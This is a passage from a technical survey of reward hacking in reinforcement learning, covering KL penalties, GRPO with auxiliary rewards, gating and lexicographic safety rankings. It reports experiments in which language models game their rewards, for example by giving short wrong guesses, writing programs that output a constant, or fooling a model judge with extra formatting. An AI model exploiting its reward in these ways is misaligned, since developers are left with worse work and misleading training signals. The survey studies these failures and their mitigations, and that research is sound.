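| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can exploit ever rarer and larger errors as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The same gain in reward under the light tail always requires a KL divergence of about 10. Since c can be any number, a heavy tail lets the average reward grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

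Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average true value as that model, if the true value of outputs is light-tailed. Any extra reward the policy earns must then come from the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

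The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still raise true value. They worry more about training that holds KL divergence fixed, because a model can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall. A reward with an upper limit rules out the problem, though it can hide real differences among very good or very bad outcomes.

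Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked close to normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

They also searched for texts that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, and otherwise copied Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That is a very poor exploit, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

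The penalty can fail even when errors in the reward are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but they doubt that real errors are independent. In their example, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward has random errors only for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1. Extremely high rewards then come almost entirely from errors on these mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the selected outputs approaches 0. It should approach 1, because the best of these outputs need the smallest error to reach a given reward. True value stops rising in either case.

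*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a very rare output common. For the 1/t³ tail in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 13.8 to 18.4, so rarer exploits receive larger penalties. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a family of heavy tails that shrink faster than any power of t. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi divergence also kept the training reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did.

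### Penalising the situations a policy visits

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy at each step and still end up in very different situations. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of making an irreversible mistake, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence is only about 0.014 on each step before the mistake. But after 200 steps, 87% of runs under the new policy include the mistake, compared with 18% under the reference.

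Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show this in *Correlated Proxies*, using the blood sugar simulation from an earlier section. A policy trained to save money gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows much faster when a policy often visits situations that the reference rarely does. The agent maximises

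proxy return − λ × √χ²

The square root has a useful property. Moving from the reference policy to another one can change the average of any reward by at most √χ² standard deviations, measured under the reference policy. This covers the true reward, which the designer cannot observe. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

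true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy has improved by 0.4. The true reward must then have improved by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the proxy had improved by only 0.2, the bound would be negative and would guarantee nothing.

They tested the penalty in simulations where unrestrained training leads to reward hacking, including the traffic and epidemic models that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

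| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

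In the blood sugar simulation, the new penalty, which applies to changes in which situations the policy visits, closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The KL penalty on actions closed none of it. In the epidemic model, the new penalty prevented reward hacking but closed only 11% of the gap.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer could not identify without access to the true reward. The new penalty also did well over a wider range of weights, so it should be easier to tune. It is harder to compute than KL because it requires training another network to estimate how the visited situations have changed.

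For a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, the situations are the prompts, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visited situations, and only the choice of divergence matters. In a test with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between penalising actions and penalising situations to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

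In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that this guarantee is weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example above, their formula guarantees a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.125. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five test environments, although that is the quantity their method optimises. Both methods need an estimate of the correlation r, and neither can guarantee anything about situations the reference policy never visits.

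### When the penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes

The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities for equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. If a checking program accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, training under the penalty makes both more common but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that this can be worse than having no KL penalty. They trained a language model with 101,706 parameters to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

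When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut this share to about 2%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where the checker rejected a particular wrong answer also made that answer less likely on the one problem where the checker accepted it. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share to its original level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. At the original share, accuracy could not exceed about 0.87 even if the model never gave an answer that the checker rejected.

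The benefit of a KL penalty depends on how many problems share the mistake. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, none of the problems trained the model against it, and at a higher learning rate, training without the penalty raised its share by 60 percentage points. A KL penalty would help in that case by pulling the model back towards its original share of mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

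The evidence comes from a toy setting. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during earlier training. At the two highest learning rates, later training made even the isolated mistakes more common. They have not tested the explanation on full-sized language models.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained these models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either a rule-based check or another language model as the judge. They also tried a gradient penalty, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the network's weights change slightly. The table shows true accuracy.

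| Scoring method and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, which is harder to exploit, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. The penalty was far more useful with the judge, which models learned to fool by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. Several recent training recipes omit the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, which fits these results. The gradient penalty did best in all four cases, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer that scores well over a broad range of network weights.

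Ackermann and colleagues also tested periodically replacing the reference model with the current model. In theory, two rounds at β = 2 have the same best policy as one round at β = 1, so the probability of the bad output in the worked example would rise from 1.5% to 69%. In practice, these resets helped a 1-billion-parameter model summarise online posts. A larger reward model scored its summaries above human-written ones 78% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed reference, and no fixed β they tried did as well. Resets made no real difference to one of the other three models. The researchers attribute the gains to training settling in regions where the reward model is more accurate, which the formula for the best policy leaves out.

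## When an easily earned auxiliary term takes over language-model training

When developers train a language model to solve problems, they often add a small reward for something simple, such as a short answer or the right format. A model can learn to give short answers much more easily than correct ones, and training can push it towards short wrong answers even when the reward for brevity has a small weight. Part of the reason is how GRPO, the group-based training method mentioned earlier, turns rewards into changes to the model.

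### How GRPO scores a group of answers

For each prompt, GRPO takes these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The training program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program calculates the mean of the eight rewards and their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are.
4. Each answer gets an advantage, equal to (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
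5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

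Subtracting the mean makes a bonus for short answers equivalent to a penalty for long ones. If the program subtracts 0.1 from the reward of each long answer instead of adding 0.1 to the reward of each short one, all eight rewards and their mean are 0.1 lower, so the advantages are the same. Most of the experiments below use bonuses, but a penalty of the same size on every answer without the desired property would have the same effect under GRPO.

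Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, one of them is short, and brevity earns w. The mean reward is w/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × w/8, so the short answer's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The brevity weight w cancels, so the short wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether w is 1 or 0.1, and each long wrong answer gets −0.38. An advantage of 2.65 is the highest possible in a group of eight. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage if correctness were the only reward.

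A small weight does help when the group includes a correct answer. The table shows the advantage of one short wrong answer in two groups of eight.

| The other seven answers | Correctness and brevity both worth 1 | Correctness worth 0.9, brevity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All long and wrong | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| One long and correct, six long and wrong | 1.73 | −0.08 |

A small weight therefore gives the least protection on hard problems, where groups often contain no correct answer. One model in the experiments below solved 6.8% of problems on average before training. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one if all problems were equally hard, and more would if difficulty varied.

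### A model with two rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study this problem with a simplified model that has one prompt and two rewards. The primary reward is for the main task, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for something like brevity. Each reward is either 0 or 1. The learner chooses among three actions:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
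- A shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary reward with probability η.
- An honest attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the primary reward with probability ρ, or nothing.

The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often an honest attempt succeeds when it cannot earn both.

Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and training uses the sum of the rewards. An honest attempt earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the auxiliary reward 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01. The shortcut earns the primary reward 10% of the time and the auxiliary reward every time, for an average total of 1.10. The shortcut's advantage is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so it scores higher whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

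Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the shortcut, whatever the learner's initial probabilities. The theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the rewards (one that gives the same score if the two rewards swap values), provided that earning one reward scores higher than earning none and earning both scores at least as high as earning one. In one calculation, the learner started with 45% honest attempts and 5% shortcuts. Honest attempts became more common at first, so a developer who stopped checking early would have seen only improvement. After about 10,000 updates, the learner chose the shortcut 99% of the time.

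The theorem assumes that the shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and that each update follows the average over all possible groups instead of one random group. It also assumes that the learner can adjust its three probabilities freely, whereas a language model uses the same network weights for every prompt. Convergence can be very slow. One case took a million updates, compared with 500 training steps in the paper's experiments with language models.

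Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If only the primary reward matters, the learner has failed whenever honest attempts could have succeeded. If the designer also values the auxiliary reward, the shortcut is worse only when ρ times the value of the primary reward exceeds the value of the auxiliary reward. In this model, a designer who valued brevity as much as correctness would have no reason to object to the shortcut.

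Most designers would give correctness a larger weight. The theorem does not cover unequal weights, so Li and colleagues calculated their effect numerically for groups of eight, with rewards that are never compatible (η = 0). The table shows the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which the learner still settles on honest attempts.

| ρ | Starting with 85% honest attempts | Starting with 60% shortcuts |
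|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Any fraction below 1 | Any fraction below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

When ρ was 0.2 or lower, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the primary weight was too large from either starting point. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for some may fail on others.

The theorem also covers Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The weights keep their effect in that variant, and training favors honest attempts whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr. GRPO only at equal weights, so they did not test how well a small auxiliary weight works.

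### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Gating gives credit for an auxiliary term only when the main task has succeeded. Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating. With one auxiliary reward, it is

gated reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the auxiliary bonus. With several auxiliary rewards, each has its own λ, and both brackets contain a sum over all of them. The table compares the gated reward with three other ways to combine correctness and brevity.

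| Answer | Average | 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | Minimum of the two | Gated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all eight answers are wrong and one is short, they all get a gated reward of 0, so every advantage is also 0. Li and colleagues prove that in the simplified model, gating on the primary reward makes the learner settle on honest attempts for any positive λ, provided ρ > 0 and η < 1.

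Gating still lets the model trade some accuracy for brevity. At λ = 1, a long correct answer earns half as much as a short correct one. If a model is right 50% of the time with long answers and 30% of the time with short ones, the short answers have the higher expected reward, 0.30 compared with 0.25. The simplified model leaves out this trade-off because its shortcut never earns both rewards more often than an honest attempt does. Strictly ranking correctness above brevity, which the next section covers, would prevent the trade-off.

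### What happened to trained models

Li and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems, with at most 512 tokens per answer. In one setting, they added an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might really use. In the other, they imitated a faulty grader by rewarding negative final answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of problems.

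The table shows pass@4, the proportion of held-out problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts. Before training, this was 0.140 for the smaller model and 0.076 for the larger one.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Average tokens (brevity, 4B) | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
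| Sum with equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gating, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When trained on the sum, both models stopped working through problems and guessed. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the smaller model replied with "Answer" and the number 1. The correct answer is 4. The larger model's score of 0.220 is still higher than before training, but probably because its original answers averaged 497 tokens and often hit the length limit, so training on correctness alone is the better comparison.

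An auxiliary weight of 0.1 failed on both models when the auxiliary term rewarded brevity. When the term rewarded negative answers, the same weight worked on the larger model but failed on the smaller one. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. With each weight, the model ended up giving negative answers almost every time, and lower weights only delayed this.

The difference between the two models fits the calculation about hard problems. Both solved few problems at first, but when Li and colleagues trained them on correctness alone, the larger model reached 50% accuracy and the smaller one 31%. The larger model's groups were therefore more likely to include a correct answer as training went on, which would have made the small weight more effective. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

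The Lagrangian rule adds the auxiliary reward times a Lagrange multiplier and requires at least half of all answers to earn the auxiliary reward. Once more than half did, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The models still did not recover, probably because by then they were writing so few worked solutions that training had little to reinforce. The requirement was also unreasonable for negative answers, since a model cannot give them half the time and still be right on most problems. The brevity result is the fairer test, because the gated models gave short answers more than half the time while remaining much more accurate.

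The minimum rule gives no reward for short wrong answers, but it also gives none for long correct ones. At first, a model may be able to solve a problem only by working through it at length, which earns nothing, while a short guess earns the full reward whenever it happens to be right. In the other setting, only the 5% of problems with negative answers could earn any reward.

Adding a KL penalty to the sum did not help either. The models still collapsed at a weight of 0.01 and barely learned anything at a weight of 1. Li and colleagues did not report any weights in between, so a moderate penalty might have worked better.

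The same failure occurred when the models wrote programs. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, and another was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. On the larger model, training on the sum of the rewards reduced pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond limit and to 0.108 with the 3-millisecond limit. Gating kept it at 0.595 and 0.585. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the model trained on the sum wrote programs that output a constant without reading the input.

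Models that were more accurate to begin with did better under the brevity reward. Two Llama models started at 50% and 55% accuracy on the easier problems Li and colleagues chose for them. After training with the Lagrangian rule, both were above 60%, close to the 66% and 63% they reached with gating, though both reached 77% with correctness alone. With the sum, the larger Llama model learned to solve many problems in fewer than 128 tokens instead of giving up. Qwen3-30B, which could write up to 4,096 tokens, ended at 58% with the sum, 66% with gating and 71% with correctness alone. But the reward for negative answers still reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 4% with the sum, and both Llama models collapsed under the sum and the Lagrangian rule. Greater skill seems to help when a correct answer can also earn the auxiliary reward, but not when the two rewards conflict.

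Gating also had side effects. With the gated brevity reward, 39% of the smaller model's answers were both short and wrong. When it trained on correctness alone, only 11% of its answers were short, whether right or wrong. The gate gives no credit for short wrong answers but doesn't penalise them more than long wrong ones, so a model that learns to answer briefly on problems it can solve can start doing the same on problems it can't. The larger model's accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50% to 44%.

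Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to the smaller model, whose accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%. This may also be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65 for any positive λ. A developer who wants a slight preference for brevity therefore cannot rely on a small λ to produce it.

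### Choosing the primary reward

When a model is trained to solve mathematics problems, correctness clearly comes first. When the priority is less clear, Li and colleagues propose choosing the primary reward from data. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure the KL divergence per token between each copy and the starting model. The reward that changed the model least becomes the primary one.

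The idea is that training on a reward with a shortcut should move the model a long way, because the shortcut is usually text the starting model would almost never write, such as the same negative number after every problem. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 with brevity alone and 1.01 with correctness alone. The method selected correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tested.

The method's choice depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Li and colleagues measured it on text that the trained copy wrote, which includes any new shortcut. On text from the starting model, where the shortcut rarely appears, the divergence for Qwen3-4B was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the method would have chosen brevity.

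The method assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. For example, the starting model might already earn a reward for writing in English almost every time. Training on that reward would hardly change the model, so the method could choose it as the primary reward, and gating would then not protect correctness.

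Li and colleagues also state that their method doesn't handle several primary rewards, that the separate training runs require extra computation, and that their proofs cover only two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Their experiments used artificial auxiliary rewards with sharp cut-offs, so a nine-token guess and a 199-token solution earned the same brevity reward. A penalty that rose gradually with length might have had a different effect.

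### Rescaling each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why one reward takes over. GRPO adds the rewards before standardising, so a reward that varies more between answers has more influence on the total. Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.1. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 and the second's is 5/5.1 ≈ 0.98, so the reward that varies less has little effect on training.

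MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. In the example, both correlations become 0.71. A developer also no longer has to worry about each reward's scale.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model prompted for easily readable Japanese learned to reply in simple English instead, which scored highly on the readability measure. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A separate language model judged the MO-GRPO translations better than the original model's 69% of the time, and the GRPO translations better than the original model's 36% of the time.

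When the target language was Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, which reduced the share to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, the judge rated the two methods almost equally. An ordinary penalty fixed most of the problem once the designers knew about the exploit and could detect it reliably.

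Li and colleagues' results with MO-GRPO were much worse. On Qwen3-4B, its pass@4 was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the reward for negative answers, no better than the plain sum. It also collapsed on the smaller Qwen model and in the programming tasks.

The settings differ in how often the main reward gives useful information. A translation gets a graded accuracy score, so the scores in almost every group show which versions are more accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an answer was either right or wrong, and many groups had no right answer. All the correctness rewards in such a group are 0, so rescaling them changes nothing. If only one answer in the group is short, it still gets an advantage of 2.65 from brevity.

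Rescaling can even reinforce the shortcut when the group does contain a correct answer. Suppose one of eight answers is long and correct, one is short and wrong, and six are long and wrong. The short wrong answer's advantage is 1.73 under GRPO with equal weights and 2.27 under MO-GRPO. The correct answer also gets 2.27 under MO-GRPO, so the method reinforces both equally.

Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover MO-GRPO. In their numerical calculations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO settled on the shortcut when η was below 0.18. Above that value, it could settle on either action, depending on where it started. Ichihara and colleagues weight the rescaled rewards equally and warn that this is unsuitable when one reward matters more than another, such as safety compared with style. They suggest adding weights after rescaling but did not test any.

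Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do include weights in *GDPO*. Their method also standardises each reward within its group, but then multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up, and rescales the totals across a whole batch of prompts. They were concerned that GRPO discards information. If one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

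GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and more answers stayed within the length limit.

GDPO also preserves the effect of a small weight in the example where all eight answers are wrong. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answer's advantage is 0.1 × 2.65, or about 0.26, before the final rescaling. If correctness has a weight of 1, a single correct answer in another group has an advantage of 2.65. The final rescaling divides both by the same number, so the correct answer keeps ten times as much influence. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO but not GDPO, so their results do not show that GDPO would fail in the same way.

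However, Liu and colleagues found that even with their method, when one reward was much easier to earn than another, models often concentrated on the easy one regardless of the weights. Their remedy, which they credit to earlier work, is another form of gating, in which the model receives the easy reward only if the harder one reaches a set threshold. This improved performance on the priority task more than a larger weight did, and afterwards the models also responded better to changes in the weights. On this evidence, rescaling can complement gating but does not replace it.

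*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two rewards differently, for models that write mathematical proofs. A proof checker determines whether an answer's advantage is positive or negative, and auxiliary rewards affect only its size, so a short invalid proof cannot have a positive advantage. When the rewards are summed, a long valid proof can have a negative advantage, for example if the other seven proofs in its group are valid and short, and gating doesn't prevent this either. If none of the first attempts is valid, GDEPO also makes more, up to a limit, until it finds a valid proof to compare with the others. GDEPO beat existing methods on three sets of problems, but it also trains for extra steps on hard problems, so the gains cannot be credited to the change in scoring alone.

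### Removing the auxiliary reward during training

Some auxiliary rewards are useful mainly at the start of training, when the model rarely succeeds at the whole task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers using software tools. The outcome reward was for the finished edit, and the process reward came from a second language model that scored each step. The researchers standardised the two rewards separately and gave the process reward a weight of 0.5.

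With that weight fixed throughout, the process reward kept rising but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The model had learned to inspect more images and call more tools, and it often ran out of its allowance before submitting anything. In another version, Zhao and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30.

| Training | Overall score | Score on fine editing | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit |
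|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

Nearly all of the gain over training on outcomes alone came from fine editing, the longest type of task, where the model adds sound and transitions. On the three shorter types, the average score was almost the same, at 0.568 compared with 0.559. Reducing the weight did not remove all of the unwanted behaviour. The model still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes, and it hit a limit more often.

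The timing of the reduction probably matters. The Lagrangian multiplier in Li and colleagues' experiments also fell to zero, but only after most answers were earning the auxiliary reward. Zhao and colleagues began reducing the weight while the outcome reward was still improving. They chose when to start after seeing the results with a fixed weight, so a developer with a new task might need one failed training run first.

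This approach suits auxiliary rewards that help the model learn and are then no longer needed. A penalty for harm, however, is meant to keep working. Knox and colleagues' schedule for collision penalties, for example, raises the weight over time. If the designer instead reduced the penalty to zero, the reward would no longer discourage the harm, and further training could bring the harm back whenever it helped with the task.

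## Ranking objectives instead of adding them

Designers can also rank a penalty above the task reward instead of adding the two, so that no amount of task reward makes up for a harm. The usual method is a lexicographic order, which compares policies on the penalty first and uses the task reward only to break ties.

### Five ways to drive

Suppose a driving agent has five possible policies, and avoiding collisions comes first.

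| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 0 | 20 |
| Careful | 0 | 60 |
| Normal | 1 | 90 |
| Brisk | 3 | 92 |
| Fast | 5 | 100 |

A strict ranking selects careful driving, which ties with crawling on collisions and earns more. With a weighted sum, the choice depends on λ, the penalty for each collision in the middle column. Fast driving scores highest if λ is below 2.5, normal driving if λ is between 2.5 and 30, and careful driving if λ is above 30. Brisk driving never scores highest, because it scores below fast driving when λ is under 4 and below normal driving when λ is over 1.

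A thresholded ranking treats policies as equal on the first objective if they all meet a set standard. If the standard is at most three collisions, only fast driving fails it, and brisk driving ranks first because it has the highest task reward of the remaining policies. This is close to the constrained problem described earlier. But if no policy meets the standard, the constrained problem has no solution, while the ranking still selects the policy with the fewest collisions.

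### Learning with a tolerance

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a separate set of estimates for each objective. Q₁(s, a) is the return it expects on the first objective after taking action a in state s, and Q₂(s, a) is the same for the second. To choose an action, the agent:

1. Starts with every available action.
2. Keeps those whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ (tau) of the highest.
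3. From these, keeps those whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest remaining value.
4. Picks at random from what is left.

Occasionally it takes a completely random action instead, so that it keeps exploring.

The agent needs the tolerance because it learns from samples, and its estimates for two equally safe actions will almost never match exactly. Suppose an obstacle blocks its way:

| Action | True safety value | Estimated safety value | Estimated task return |
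|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go round | 0 | −0.01 | 8 |
| Push through | −0.40 | −0.40 | 10 |

With no tolerance, the agent waits and loses 6 points of task return because of an estimation error of 0.01. With τ = 0.05, it goes around the obstacle. With τ = 0.5, all three actions count as equally safe, so it pushes through.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. As printed, the last condition fails whenever two actions tie exactly, which is the only case where the second objective matters. They presumably mean the smallest gap between actions whose values differ. They concede that a designer generally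 can't know this gap in advance.

For any other tolerance τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is provably at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this is 5. If each collision carries a penalty of 1, the agent could cause up to five more discounted collisions than the safest policy, because it may give up 0.05 at every step. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would require a τ of 0.001, which may be smaller than the errors in the estimates. The same bound holds for the second objective, but there is no such guarantee for a third.

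Their other method trains the policy directly, using Lagrange multipliers to improve the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level the agent has already reached. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit, which Skalse and colleagues consider useful when they want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe it can be.

They compared both methods with constrained methods, including Reward Constrained Policy Optimization from the earlier section, in three simulations with ten runs each:

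- **CartSafe:** The agent swings up and balances a pole on a cart, and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. Most methods learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the agent using separate estimates earned the most, about as much as agents that ignored the cost.
- **GridNav:** The agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and on 10% of steps the environment moves it in a random direction. The agent using separate estimates was the safest but earned no reward. The lexicographic agents with multipliers were about as safe as Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and earned the most.
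- **Intersection:** A car earns 10 for getting through dense traffic and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. Every method had about the same collision cost as an agent acting at random, but they still increased their reward.

The random moves in GridNav may explain why the safest agent earned nothing, though the paper does not test this. These moves make routes near unsafe squares slightly risky, so few routes are equally safe, and the agent has a reason to stay wherever the risk is lowest.

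Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as failing gracefully, because the agents made progress on the second objective when the first was too hard. For a safety penalty, though, this is a bad outcome, because a car that cannot learn to avoid collisions still learns to drive through the traffic. With a fixed limit, the designer could at least have noticed the problem from a multiplier that kept growing, but a strict ranking sets no limit and so provides no such signal.

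Researchers are still improving these algorithms. *LPPG-RL* (2025) reports better performance and stability than Skalse and colleagues' multiplier method, and *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward for agents that learn only from recorded data.

### Low-impact agents

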